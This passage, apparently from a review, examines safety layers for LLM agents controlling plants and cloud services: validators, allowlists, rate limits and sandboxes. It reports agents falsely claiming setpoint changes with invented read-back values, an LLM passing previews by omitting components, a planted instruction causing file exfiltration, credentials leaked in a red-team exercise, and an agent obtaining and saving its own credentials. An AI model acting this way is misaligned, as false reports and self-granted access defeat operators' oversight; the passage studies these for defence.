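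Vyas and Mercangöz used four small models: OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.2 3B. None is nearly as capable as the strongest models of late 2026. In the main trials, each model made one decision per fault and could make another only if a new top-priority alarm sounded or another pump failed. In a separate set, GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes for as long as the fault lasted. They did 500 runs in total, one for each combination of model, schedule, validator and scenario.

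### Five ways of validating an action

The simplest version checks plans only against the allowlist, so the first permitted plan goes ahead. The other four versions can reject a plan and return it with a reason, and the agent gets at most four attempts per decision.

One validator is an LLM judge, a second call to the same model that reviews the plan against written criteria, such as whether it addresses the suspected fault and whether it pushes the process towards a protective limit. The judge does not simulate anything, and because it is the same model, it may repeat the proposer's mistakes. An LLM's own physical predictions may also be unreliable. In the 2025 study by Vyas and Mercangöz, an LLM's estimate of a small heater's temperature was 3.3 degrees too high after only 30 seconds.

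The digital twin starts from the plant's exact state at the moment of decision and simulates the next 30 minutes with the plan applied. It keeps the faults that are already active but excludes later events, including the end of a fault. A plan passes if the abnormal readings return to acceptable values for at least two minutes, without breaching a protective limit or setting off a new high-priority alarm.

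If no plan passes, the validator compares each one with a simulation in which the agent does nothing. It ranks the plans by whether they avoid a plant stop and, if none does, by how long they delay it. It breaks ties by the number of readings that remain abnormal, and then by how much of the 30 minutes the plant spends outside its acceptable region. The best plan goes ahead only if it beats doing nothing, and the agent decides again ten minutes later.

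The last two validators use ADMIT, short for Admissible Decisions for Machine Interventions. ADMIT requires the agent to submit a structured record with each command, citing its evidence, the hazard it addresses and the procedural checks behind it. The record passes through a series of gates:

| Gate | What it checks |
|---|---|
| T0, record | The record is complete and its references are valid |
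| T1, evidence | The cited evidence exists in a trusted log and is sufficient for this command |
| T2, hazard | The record identifies the relevant hazard |
| T3, permission | The agent's authority, the plant's operating mode and the written procedures allow the command |
| T4, consequences | A 30-minute simulation shows no breach of a limit and no large loss of safety margin |

The trusted log contains measurements, alarms and equipment states. The LLM's diagnosis does not count as evidence, so an agent cannot justify opening a vent by asserting that the pressure is high. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) adds that an agent's authority may shrink during an incident but never grows at the model's request. A good result at one gate cannot make up for a failure at another. Engineers write all these rules, and a pass shows only that one action satisfied one set of them.

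Vyas and Mercangöz tested gates T0 to T3 alone and then with T4 added. T4 uses a safety margin, which for a reading with an upper limit is

*m* = (*L* − *s*) / (*L* − *s*₀)

where *s* is the predicted value, *s*₀ the normal value and *L* the protective limit. The margin is 1 in normal operation and 0 at the limit. For a lower limit, both differences change sign. T4 takes the smallest margin of any reading at any time during the 30 minutes. It rejects a plan that crosses a limit, or one for which

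smallest margin with the plan < smallest margin with no action − 0.2

For example, the column's pressure is normally 1.0 bar, and the protective system stops the plant at 1.35 bar. Suppose the simulation predicts a peak of 1.14 bar if the agent does nothing and 1.245 bar under its plan, and that no other reading comes closer to its limit. The margins are

no action: (1.35 − 1.14) / (1.35 − 1.0) = 0.21 / 0.35 = 0.6

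plan: (1.35 − 1.245) / (1.35 − 1.0) = 0.105 / 0.35 = 0.3

T4 requires a margin of at least 0.4, so it rejects this plan even though the pressure never reaches the limit. A plan with a peak of 1.175 bar has a margin of 0.5 and would pass, although it is worse than doing nothing. If the plant will stop within 30 minutes whatever the agent does, T4 rejects a plan that only delays the stop, but the digital-twin validator can accept it.

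### Plant stops by model and validator

The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios, compared with 18 when there was no agent.

| Validator | GPT-5 nano, acting repeatedly | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the allowlist | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| LLM judge | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Digital twin | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| ADMIT T0–T4 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
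| ADMIT T0–T3 | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

In the main trials, GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B each had 7 stops without validation. With validation, they had 5 to 8, with an average of 6.8. Both results are far below 18, so nearly all the improvement came from having an agent that could start a standby pump or adjust a setpoint. With only one run per combination, a difference of one or two stops could easily be chance.

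The evidence for simulation in particular is weak. In the main trials, the version with the digital twin performed the same as the unvalidated version for three models and avoided one more stop for Llama. GPT-5 nano and Llama did best with gates T0 to T3, which don't use simulation. Adding the T4 simulation made both perform worse, though it may have helped Qwen slightly.

Validation had a clearer benefit when GPT-5 nano could act every five minutes, perhaps because an agent that intervenes more often has more chances to do harm. The plant stopped nine times without validation and five times with the digital twin. In the leaking-drum scenario, the unvalidated agent lowered the setpoint for the drum's liquid level. The controller then withdrew more liquid from the already leaking drum, and the plant stopped at about minute 23 instead of minute 46. The command was on the allowlist and within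 its range, so only a check on its effects could have shown the problem. With the digital twin, the agent cut the feed rate and raised a temperature setpoint, which kept enough liquid in the drum until the leak ended. Overall, however, gates T0 to T3 again did as well as the twin.

Gates T0 to T3 had the largest effect on Llama, reducing its stops from 13 to 7, but most of that reduction did not come from blocking bad commands. In the four scenarios with a single failed pump, Llama did nothing without the gates, but with them it started the standby pump within two and a half minutes. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest that the structured record and the feedback guided the model towards a useful command. If so, the gates mainly helped a weak agent do its job.

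The LLM judge worsened the results for Llama, which had 15 stops, and for GPT-5 nano when it acted repeatedly, which had 11. The judge approved some plans that led to stops and rejected others that might have helped. It did not change the number of stops for Qwen or Mistral.

In seven scenarios, most versions of the agent failed. Three involved the leaking drum and four the loss of condenser cooling. For those four, Vyas and Mercangöz tried a catalogue of single actions in simulation, from starting pumps to emergency cooling, and found none that kept the plant within its limits. A combination of actions might still work. In such a case, the right response for a supervisory agent may be to call a person or begin an orderly shutdown, and a dry run can show the need for this before the protective system has to act.

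### Rejected proposals and the cost of checking

The digital twin mostly rejected plans that did not fully restore normal operation. When GPT-5 nano acted repeatedly, the twin accepted its first proposal in only 3 per cent of decisions, so the agent depended heavily on retries and on the rule that allows partial remedies. The ADMIT gates mostly rejected plans because of problems in the record, such as a missing procedural step or cited evidence that was not in the trusted log. A high rejection rate therefore does not show that an agent proposed many dangerous actions.

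To test the gates, Vyas and Mercangöz also gave them 20 deliberately inadmissible proposals, one for each scenario. The gates blocked 12: four that tried to bypass a protective function, six that requested emergency equipment without the required evidence, and two that skipped steps in a procedure. They did not block the other eight. Both researchers helped to design ADMIT, so this was not an independent evaluation.

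Checking cost little but took a lot of time. The 100 main runs with GPT-5 nano cost $1.58 in OpenAI fees. An average decision took 8 seconds without validation, 20 with the judge, 28 with gates T0 to T3, 99 with T4 added and 118 with the digital twin. The simulation itself took up most of the twin's time. The other three models ran on the researchers' own hardware and were often much slower. Mistral with the digital twin took an average of 405 seconds.

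These delays did not affect the results because the simulated plant was paused while the agent and validator worked, but a real plant would have kept running. In the fastest-moving scenario, the failure of one pump stops the plant about seven minutes after the fault begins, so Mistral's decision would, on average, have arrived at about the time of the stop, or after it.

Vyas and Mercangöz also estimated that, without an agent, the 20 scenarios cost $399,000 compared with fault-free operation. The validated versions of the three better models recovered between $209,000 and $265,000 of this. About 90 per cent of the original loss comes from an assumed fixed charge of $20,000 per stop, so the dollar figures mostly reflect the number of stops.

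### An exact copy and a short horizon

Even these modest results depended on a perfect simulation. OperAItor's twin was an exact copy of the plant, with the same equations, the true state and the actual faults. In a real plant, engineers have to estimate all of these from imperfect sensors. In one scenario, the reactor's pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar too low, so it shows 2.6 bar when the true pressure is 3.8 bar. The first protective limit is 4.0 bar. A twin that relied on this sensor would start 1.4 bar below the limit, while the plant was only 0.2 bar below it. A plan might then pass the dry run but trigger the interlock almost at once in the plant. OperAItor's twin started from the true pressure, so the experiment did not test this kind of error.

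Vyas and colleagues also point out in *From Detection to Action* that a twin can test an action only against faults someone has already modelled. But the main argument for using an LLM is that it might handle faults nobody foresaw, since conventional automation can deal with the expected ones. The dry run is therefore least reliable for the unforeseen faults, where the agent would be most useful. They suggest testing each action against a range of possible conditions, or recalibrating the twin as the plant runs. Either would make the check more cautious about errors in the model, but the twin would still lack a model of unknown faults.

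A 30-minute simulation also misses slow failures. In three of OperAItor's scenarios, a plant left alone with a persistent fault runs for more than two and a half hours before stopping. A simulation run soon after the fault begins would show the plant still operating half an hour later, so an action that causes a stop an hour after that could pass the check. Repeating the check at intervals helps, provided a remedy is still available when the simulation first shows the danger. A longer simulation takes more time to run and allows more model error to accumulate. Misra and colleagues require the people who set up the check to fix its length in advance, so that the agent cannot shorten it to leave out a delayed consequence.

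### Previews and imitated tools in software

Software engineers use simpler dry runs. Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud services from code, has a plan command that lists what it would create, change or delete. In Kubernetes, the server can run its usual checks on a request without saving the result. Neither preview runs the changed service under real traffic, so a release that slowly fills the memory can pass both.

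A preview also checks whether a change is valid, but not whether it is what the user needs. *Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis* (2026) describes an LLM that writes Terraform code and repairs it whenever the preview reports an error, much as an industrial agent revises a rejected plan. The LLM is instructed to "favor a plan-clean configuration over completeness", so it can pass the preview by leaving something out. *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025) reports that some LLM-written code lacked entire components that the user's goal required, a different problem from the missing details that a format check can find.

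Predicting the physical effects of a software change requires a model of the equipment. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) proposes a digital twin of a whole data centre, including its power supply, cooling and network. In one example, an agent moves computing work to a different rack and overloads the cooling circuit there, which forces the whole rack to slow down. A list of software changes would show that the work had moved, but not that the cooling circuit would be overloaded. The paper does not test the proposed design in an experiment.

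Researchers have also tested agents in simulations before deployment. ToolEmu, from 2023, used a language model to simulate high-stakes tools, so that researchers could look for risky behaviour at scale without touching the real ones. AgentDojo followed with tests in which outside data contained planted instructions. ADMITBench extends this work to industrial agents, replacing the language-model simulator with a plant simulation and written rules. Such tests can reveal a tendency to act badly, but they do not check the particular command that an agent is about to send. They are also safe only if the simulation is cut off from live systems.

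### Changes between the check and the action

A dry run can be accurate and still approve the wrong action if the plant changes before the command arrives. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) defines it for LLM agents as a case where an attacker or an ordinary outside process changes a state after the agent reads or validates it but before the agent acts on it. For example, an agent might confirm that a standby server is idle and then shut it down just after another program has moved customers onto it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, lists only two papers on the problem. One of them found it in ten open-source browser agents, since a page can change between the agent's plan and its click.

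In a plant this happens without any attacker, because the process keeps changing while the LLM runs. In their 2025 study, Vyas and Mercangöz connected an agent to two small laboratory heaters, one of them cooled by a fan. Decisions took an average of 34 seconds on the real heaters and 12 seconds on a digital twin that paused for the agent. They attribute the difference mainly to the heaters, which kept running on the previous command while the agent computed the next one. By the time of a retry, the temperatures no longer matched the model's predictions. This mismatch led to further retries, which gave the heaters more time to drift. Vyas and Mercangöz moved most of their tests to the twin, where the results were repeatable but the problem did not arise.

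A safety layer can narrow the gap by rereading the plant's state just before it sends the command and discarding the approval if the state has changed too much or the approval is too old. The simulation can also start from the state the plant will probably have reached by the time the decision is ready. For slow actions, such as a gradual change of setpoint, the 2026 tutorial recommends comparing the plant's actual path with the predicted one while the action is under way. If the two diverge, either the model was wrong or something has changed, and the system can stop the action.

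## Tests of allowlists and rate limits on working equipment

Few researchers have let an LLM change settings on working equipment. Of the 66 studies reviewed in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, only four reached the pilot stage, and those four describe three deployments. In one, an LLM chose temperature settings in a real office for about seven and a half weeks. None of the control prototypes had a formal layer of constraints between the LLM and the equipment.

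Joo and Kim published a live test of such a layer in October 2026. Their air-drying plant consists of commercial machines, and several research groups use it every day. The agent had write access, through the safety layer, for 14 runs. In eight, it had to make the air leaving the chamber slightly more humid by raising the dew point from below −24 °C to between −24 and −21 °C. In the other six, it had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, and a rise of 0.3 to 0.9 °C counted as success.

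In each run the agent could change only one setpoint. In the humidity task it could set the air handler's humidity setpoint between 3 and 7 per cent, and in the temperature task it could set the supply-air temperature between 15 and 21 °C. The agent knew its goal but not which setpoint it could change or by how much, so it had to learn the limits from the layer's refusals. Most runs used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with about 750 billion parameters, and some of the humidity runs used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol. Every ten minutes a script prompted the agent to continue. The script ended the run after five refusals in a row and restored the original setpoint after every run.

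### The checks in order

The table lists the layer's checks in order, with the number of commands each one blocked. The last four checks make up the guard that the plant's software applies to automated setpoint changes.

| Check | A command fails if | Refusals in 14 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted setpoint | it names a setpoint that is not on the list for this run | 15 |
| Permitted range | the new value is outside the range for this run | 0 |
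| Recent human change | a person has written to the plant recently | 0 |
| Absolute limits | the new value is outside the guard's fixed limits | 0 |
| Step size | it moves the setpoint too far at once | 1 |
| Hourly and cumulative change | it would take the total of recent changes too high | 9, all cumulative |
| Waiting time | it comes too soon after the previous change | 0 |

The limits on change overlap, but each one blocks some changes that the others allow. Suppose the layer allowed steps of 1 °C at least ten minutes apart and had no other limits on change. An agent starting at the bottom of the supply-air range, 15 °C, could reach the top, 21 °C, in 50 minutes. With an hourly limit of 2 °C, this would take a little over two hours. The cumulative limit in the experiment, 3 °C, would stop the agent at 18 °C however long it waited.

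The designer also has to decide whether the cumulative limit applies to the setpoint's distance from its starting value or to its total movement in both directions. An agent that has raised the setpoint by the full 3 °C can still lower it if the limit applies to distance, but cannot correct its mistake if the limit applies to total movement.

A layer can also trim an excessive command instead of refusing it. Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, did this on the fans and water valves of a large Google data centre. Their controller first spent a few hours trying random settings to learn how the server floor responded. Every 30 seconds it chose a random change *v*, no larger than Δ in either direction, and set the next value of each control to

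*u*(next) = max(*u*min, min(*u*max, *u*(now) + *v*))

If a fan is at 78 per cent of full speed, its permitted maximum is 80 and the random change is +5, the formula gives 80, not 83. The permitted range came from past operating data, and each step was capped because large jumps can wear out the hardware. Within these limits, random experiments on a live server floor were safe enough to be worthwhile. Three hours of these experiments produced a controller whose fan power and water costs were about 7 per cent lower than those of one trained on a week of ordinary operating records, when both kept conditions close to target.

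Trimming suits a numerical controller, which reads the new value at the next step and continues from there. Refusal seems better for an LLM, because an LLM that requested 83 and got 80 may go on reasoning as if it had 83. A refusal at least makes clear that nothing changed.

### What the layer refused

The agents sent 61 commands to the layer, which refused 25 of them. Fifteen of the refused commands named a setpoint that the run did not allow (the chilled-water setpoint eleven times, the drying rotor's three times and the fan's once). Nine would have exceeded the cumulative limit, and one was too large a step. Two further commands never reached the layer, because they named a setpoint that nobody can write to on this plant. All setpoint changes during the runs went through the layer.

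The most common refused request was a sensible one. According to the plant's own documentation, which the agent could consult, the chilled water should be adjusted together with the supply air. The figures therefore should not be read as 25 accidents avoided. If the agent had been told which setpoint it could use, it would presumably have made fewer such requests. Joo and Kim conclude from the refusals that an agent with a narrow goal and wide access tries every setpoint that its knowledge of the plant connects to the goal.

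The refusals did not prevent the agents from doing their job. On one night an agent tried to change the drying rotor, was refused, and ten seconds later raised the humidity setpoint from 5 to 6 per cent, which was enough. All eight humidity runs reached the target, 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command. Four of the six temperature runs reached theirs, after about an hour. The other two started with the chamber still warm from other people's experiments, so it is unclear whether they could have reached the target. In one of these the agent sent no command for three hours, and the script stopped the other after 41 minutes.

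The four successful temperature runs reached the target band sooner than the chamber's reported time constant would suggest. Joo and Kim put that constant at about three hours, which normally means that the chamber completes 63 per cent of a change in that time. At that rate, even an immediate 3 °C change in the supply air would have warmed the chamber by less than 0.2 °C after an hour, and the target band began at 0.3 °C. Either the chamber responds faster than this figure implies or something else helped to warm it. An agent was in charge in every run, so there is no unattended run for comparison. This leaves doubt about how much the agents achieved but does not affect the evidence on whether the layer held.

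### A cumulative limit in numbers

The temperature task is a rare published case in which a reader can work out what a rate limit allows. The chamber eventually warms by 0.15 to 0.2 °C for each degree added to the supply-air setpoint. The cumulative limit was 3 °C, so the most the agent could warm the chamber was between

0.15 × 3 = 0.45 °C and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 °C

or about half a degree. The agent could misread a sensor, follow a planted instruction or keep pushing upwards all night, and the chamber would still end up only about half a degree warmer than it otherwise would have been. If only the permitted range of 6 °C had applied, the figure would have been about 1 °C.

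The same limit also restricts useful work. Warming the chamber by the requested 0.6 °C requires changing the setpoint by 3 to 4 °C, which is at or above the limit. The agent could enter the target band, since warming the chamber by 0.3 °C requires a setpoint change of only 1.5 to 2 °C, but it could barely reach the middle of the band. It reached the cumulative limit in the first temperature run. In one run it kept requesting further changes after reaching the limit, until five refusals in a row ended the run.

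Where the response is proportional, a cumulative limit caps requested and mistaken warming at the same amount. An owner who wanted an agent to deliver 2 °C of warming would need a cumulative limit of 10 to 13 °C, and would have to accept that an error could also warm the chamber by 2 °C. Refilling the allowance once a day would let the agent do more over a week, but a persistent error could then move the chamber another half a degree every day until it reached the end of the permitted range.

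The cumulative limit is especially important when the process is slow. With a time constant of three hours, only about 5 per cent of a change's effect appears in the first ten minutes. An agent that checks after ten minutes may treat the change as ineffective and request another. A required wait between changes would have to last hours to prevent this, and a wait that long would also block most legitimate corrections.

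The trading firm Knight Capital had no working limit on its total trading in August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes how a technician installing new order-routing software missed one of eight servers, which then ran code that the firm had stopped using in 2003. That code had once counted the shares traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the code, which no longer stopped. Within 45 minutes, Knight's software turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, and the firm eventually lost over $460 million. Knight required the price of individual orders to be within 9.5 per cent of the market price, but this cap did not cover the 212 orders and would have let through any number of duplicates at ordinary prices. The account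 that held the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but the limit was not connected to the software sending the orders. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then began to send duplicates too.

### Reports of changes that never happened

In at least four of the 14 runs on the air-drying plant, the agent reported setpoint changes that it had not made. In one temperature run, it sent no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, four of them with values it had supposedly read back. Twice it saw that the setpoint had not moved and attributed the difference to the plant.

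Joo and Kim had two LLM judges compare the agents' factual claims with the evidence available at the time. Depending on the run, 24 to 68 per cent of GLM-5.2's claims had no support, compared with 4 to 19 per cent for gpt-5.6-sol, which read the plant's data at every turn. One of the judges was gpt-5.6-sol itself, but the other judge's scores followed the same pattern from run to run. Putting the current readings into each prompt, and asking again when the agent answered without using a tool, seemed to help GLM-5.2. In the two runs with these changes, 31 to 38 per cent of its claims had no support, compared with 47 to 59 per cent in similar but longer runs without them.

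These false reports did no damage, because the layer kept its own log of every command and the ordinary controls held the old setpoint. But a safety layer can only check commands it receives, so if a plant relied on its agent to respond to a fault, an agent that reported a remedy and did nothing would pass every check in the table. The operators would need a separate alarm, triggered by the plant's readings or by a gap in the log.

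Control software can also report success when a command has had no effect. Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors*, connected an LLM agent to a machine that coats glass with layers a few nanometres thick. On this machine, a successful reply means only that the software has accepted the request. A safety interlock may still block the action, and the refusal then appears only in the event log. In one case the software accepted a wrongly formatted command and discarded it without logging anything, so the sender believed that a power supply was on when it was off. Penkov and colleagues therefore recommend reading the equipment's state after every command, which the safety layer on the air-drying plant does automatically.

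*APEXA* (2026) describes a further safeguard for an agent that works at a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces intense X-rays. Ordinary code checks every motor command against five limits, including position and speed. The same software shows the user a result only if there is an executed command behind it. Such a rule would have caught the invented read-back values in the Korean runs.

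### How far 14 runs can be trusted

Fourteen runs without a breach cannot rule out even a fairly common failure. A layer that failed in one run out of six on average would get through 14 runs without a failure about 8 per cent of the time. But this calculation may understate the evidence, because the layer is ordinary code that applies the same test to the same command every time. Its failures would most likely come from situations that did not arise in these runs, and there were many of those. Only three kinds of check refused anything. Nobody else wrote to the plant during a run, so the check for recent human changes had nothing to detect. No one tried to defeat the layer or plant false instructions for the agent.

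The plant also tolerated errors well, since it responded slowly and half a degree of warming put it in no danger. The test shows that a few simple limits can hold on real equipment while leaving an LLM enough room to do a modest job. It can't show how often such limits would fail across many plants, or whether limits for a refinery could be both tight enough to be safe and loose enough to be useful. Joo and Kim describe the live runs as exploratory.

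### Earlier learned controllers in cooling plants

An older kind of supervisory agent has had longer trials. From 2016, Google's data centres used neural networks, trained on data from the cooling equipment, to recommend settings that operators applied by hand. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a successor that applied its settings directly, every five minutes. This kind of controller reads only sensor values, not text, so nobody can mislead it with an instruction in a maintenance log.

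The cloud software checked each action against constraints that the data-centre operators had written, and the local control system then checked it against its own. Operators could return to the ordinary rules at any time. The improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12 per cent at launch to around 30 per cent nine months later. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range and acknowledged that this reduced the savings. This account is the company's own and gives no count of blocked actions or failures.

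*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives more detail about the limits themselves. Engineers from DeepMind, Google and the building-controls company Trane ran a learned controller on the cooling plants of a university campus and a large mixed-use building. It alternated daily with Trane's usual rule-based controller for three months at each site, and used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) fairly describes this as two field experiments rather than a broad, lasting rollout.

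The controller had to obey 59 limits on its commands and 24 limits on the resulting conditions, such as water temperature. The software only considered commands that satisfied all 59 command limits, so the engineers could guarantee that it obeyed them. They could not guarantee the other 24, because conditions also depended on the weather, the number of people in the building and the accuracy of the controller's predictions. In practice, it broke those limits about as often as the usual controller did.

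The limits were hard to write. Facility managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never needed to list every rule in advance. Some of their rules conflicted, and at times no command was permitted. The plant then went back to its usual controller, and a person had to flip a switch before the AI could resume. Engineers also found that the usual controller did things the rules forbade the AI to do, so they relaxed several of the rules. A refused command can therefore mean that the allowlist is wrong, and the people who maintain it need a way to find out.

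The effect of a limit on a command also depends on the sensor the equipment uses to follow that command. At one site the temperature sensor inside a chiller read 2 °F higher than the main sensor on the supply pipe, where the limit was 45 °F (about 7 °C). The controller learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which produced 45 °F at the main sensor and saved energy. A cap of 45 °F on the command would have blocked this harmless setting. If the chiller's sensor had instead read lower than the main sensor, the same cap could have allowed a command that broke the limit at the supply pipe.

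### One permitted command with a large effect

The half-degree bound on the air-drying plant holds because a small change in the setpoint has a small effect. Many commands don't allow small changes. For example, a chiller is either on or off, so a cap on step size cannot reduce the change to less than one whole chiller.

In the buildings that Luo and colleagues describe, a chiller could switch on and off at most once every two hours, to protect it from wear. For most other commands, the controller needed to predict only 5 to 15 minutes ahead. To turn off a chiller safely, it had to predict whether the remaining ones would provide enough cooling for the next two hours. If it was wrong, the rate limit would delay the correction. The engineers therefore wrote fixed rules for the number of chillers and let the learned model choose the other settings.

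A single command can set off a long sequence of actions. On the coating machine, the agent submits a recipe, and the machine then deposits 60 layers over more than an hour. A cap on commands per hour would not prevent this, because the agent needs only one command. The control software checks whether the agent has permission to run recipes, and interlocks protect the hardware, but neither can detect a recipe that will produce a bad coating. The agent made its first mirror using the calibration data it had been given. The mirror passed every check, but its layers were 20 per cent off the intended spacing, against an acceptance limit of 3 per cent. Once the agent received measurements of its earlier attempts, the error fell to 2.26 per cent and then 0.79 per cent.

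A spoiled mirror wastes little beyond machine time. For a more dangerous process, the contents of the recipe would need limits too. Penkov and colleagues capped how fast the power may rise, how thick a layer may be and how long a run may last, and they required a person to approve any new pair of materials. But these limits were only written instructions that the human operator had to apply. Code in the safety layer could enforce the numerical ones, much as it enforces the range of a setpoint. Checking whether a recipe within those caps will give a good mirror would take a dry run or a person who knows the machine.

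## What operators of software agents report about sandboxes

Companies that operate software agents have far more experience than researchers who test agents on plant equipment. AbdulAziz (2026), in *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows*, reports that Microsoft's agent handled more than 35,000 incidents inside the company in nine months. Most published accounts are about coding agents, which write and run programs for a developer, rather than agents that supervise live services. Both kinds run commands, read files and call other services, so they need much the same boundaries.

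Nearly all of these accounts come from companies that sell the agents and decide which incidents to publish, and none compares accident rates with and without a sandbox. The accounts are therefore weak evidence of how much harm a given boundary prevents, though they are good evidence that people can get work done inside it and that a given failure can happen.

### How a sandbox confines a software agent

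A program opens files, starts other programs and connects to the network by making requests to the operating system's kernel. A sandbox limits what those requests can achieve. The common types differ mainly in how much of the machine the agent still shares with other programs:

| Type | How it confines the agent | What the agent still shares |
|---|---|---|
| Operating-system sandbox | Kernel rules limit which folders and network addresses a command can use | The kernel and the user's machine |
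| Container | The agent gets its own view of files, running programs and the network | The kernel |
| Container with gVisor | An extra program handles most of the agent's requests before they reach the kernel | Limited access to the kernel |
| Virtual machine | The agent runs on its own kernel inside a simulated computer | The hypervisor, which is the software that runs virtual machines |

Containers share the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let code escape. Anthropic's deployment guide describes virtual machines as a strong boundary but not automatically a better one than gVisor, because their security depends on the hypervisor. The smallest virtual machines start in under 125 milliseconds, which is fast enough for an operator to give every agent its own.

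Inside a sandbox, file permissions control what the agent can read and change. An operator can make a folder read-only, or send the agent's changes to a separate layer, where a person inspects them and then applies or discards them. Read-only access can still expose passwords, which code folders often contain.

Sandboxes usually block all outbound network connections except those that pass through a proxy, a relay outside the sandbox that forwards traffic only to listed destinations. For its coding agent, Codex, OpenAI (2026) allows connections to expected destinations, always blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

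File and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (October 2025) explains that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out private files, while one with unrestricted file access could undo its network limits. The sandbox must also cover everything the agent uses. The sandbox built into Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, restricts shell commands, but file tools and plug-ins run outside it. Anthropic therefore considers it insufficient for unattended work unless the user isolates the whole program.

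### Credentials outside the sandbox

A credential is a password, key or token that proves who is making a request. If one is inside the sandbox, any program there can copy it, and a thief can use it from somewhere else. Operators therefore keep credentials outside and let the agent use them without seeing them.

When Anthropic's cloud version of Claude Code uploads code, the agent's request carries a limited credential that only a proxy outside the sandbox accepts. As Anthropic describes it, the proxy checks that the upload is going to the permitted branch, attaches the real credential and forwards the request. An intruder who took over the sandbox could upload to that branch but could not steal the real credential.

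*Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment* (Mehta, 2026) describes a stricter version for Azure SRE Agent. Ordinary programs in the sandbox that ask for a credential receive a stand-in valid for one tool call, one destination, one operation and one use. The proxy swaps it for a real, short-lived credential only after checking all four limits. Microsoft's product documentation is less clear about whether the tool's code handles tokens. In one passage the credential service issues a token to the tool's own process, but in another the tool's code never handles tokens.

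This separation prevents theft but not misuse, since the agent can still restart a server at the wrong moment without ever holding the credential.

An agent that needs several systems is harder to confine, because its sandbox has to allow access to all of them. The software company Red Hat published a design in July 2026 that splits an investigation of a failed checkout page among three agents. One reads performance measurements, another searches logs, and a third looks through notes on past incidents. Each has its own sandbox and network rules, and the system deletes the sandbox when the agent finishes. If a planted log entry misled the log agent, that agent could not reach the measurements or the notes.

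Red Hat ran this setup on a real computing cluster but with simulated data. A coordinating model still reads all three agents' summaries, so a misled agent could influence it through its summary. Anthropic warns against trusting a sub-agent's output more than raw data just because the output comes from inside the system.

### Three isolation designs at Anthropic

In its May 2026 account of containing Claude, Anthropic describes a different boundary for each of three products. The chat service claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, and the files disappear when the session ends. The agent can do very little damage there, but it also can't do much work because it has no access to the user's own files.

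Claude Code runs on a developer's machine. At first it could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Within weeks users were approving requests without much thought, and they approved about 93 per cent, according to Anthropic's records. The company then added a sandbox in which the agent can write to the project folder without asking but has no network access by default, and permission prompts fell by 84 per cent.

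That figure comes from Anthropic's internal use and counts prompts, not accidents. It shows that most of what the agent tried to do was within the boundary. It does not show whether the remaining prompts got more attention or whether fewer harmful actions went through.

The third product, Claude Cowork, is for office workers who may be unable to judge a technical command, so Anthropic concluded that the boundary should not depend on their approval. Cowork runs code in a virtual machine that can reach only the folder the user has chosen, and the folder can be read-only, writable, or writable without deletion. Credentials are kept outside the virtual machine.

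Originally the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so no outside component could grant it an exception. But if the machine failed to start, the product was unusable. Anthropic therefore moved the agent's main program out and left only code execution inside. The agent can now help diagnose a fault in its own sandbox, and Anthropic judges the loss of security minimal. Designers of supervisory agents face the same choice, since an operator may need the agent most when part of the infrastructure is down.

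### What an allowed destination grants

In one failure that Anthropic describes, a planted instruction led Claude Cowork to send a user's files to an outsider through a service on the allowlist. The allowlist worked as designed, and the product could not work without access to that service.

This leak led Anthropic to treat each allowlist entry as allowing access to every function that anyone can reach at that destination. It had previously seen an entry only as a filter on destinations. The company's proxy now also checks whether a request belongs to the user's own session.

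Likewise, suppose an agent in a plant may connect to a building-management server to change one temperature setpoint. If that server also accepts new alarm limits, the agent can change those too, unless something checks each request. Joo and Kim's safety layer avoids this by listing setpoints instead of machines.

In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into giving Claude Code a harmful prompt. Claude sent out credentials in 24 of 25 repetitions. Defences that check an action against the user's intentions could not help, because the user gave the instruction. Anthropic argues that only limits on file access and outbound traffic would have stopped the credentials from being sent.

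Anthropic also found that the standard components, such as the hypervisor and gVisor, held up in all three products, while the flaws were in software it had written itself, including the allowlist proxy. Plant owners will also need some custom software, because a safety layer has to include the setpoints and limits of a particular plant. That software won't have been hardened by years of attacks the way a widely used hypervisor has, so Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to keep the mechanism small matters most there.

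### Four unintended actions by Azure SRE Agent

Azure SRE Agent is the closest of these products to a supervisory agent because it works on live services. Mehta, who manages engineers at Microsoft, describes four cases, none involving an attacker, in which it did something nobody intended.

- During an early test the agent's access token expired. It arranged a new login, which it asked a researcher to complete, and saved the resulting credentials for later use. Other software was supposed to decide what access the agent had.
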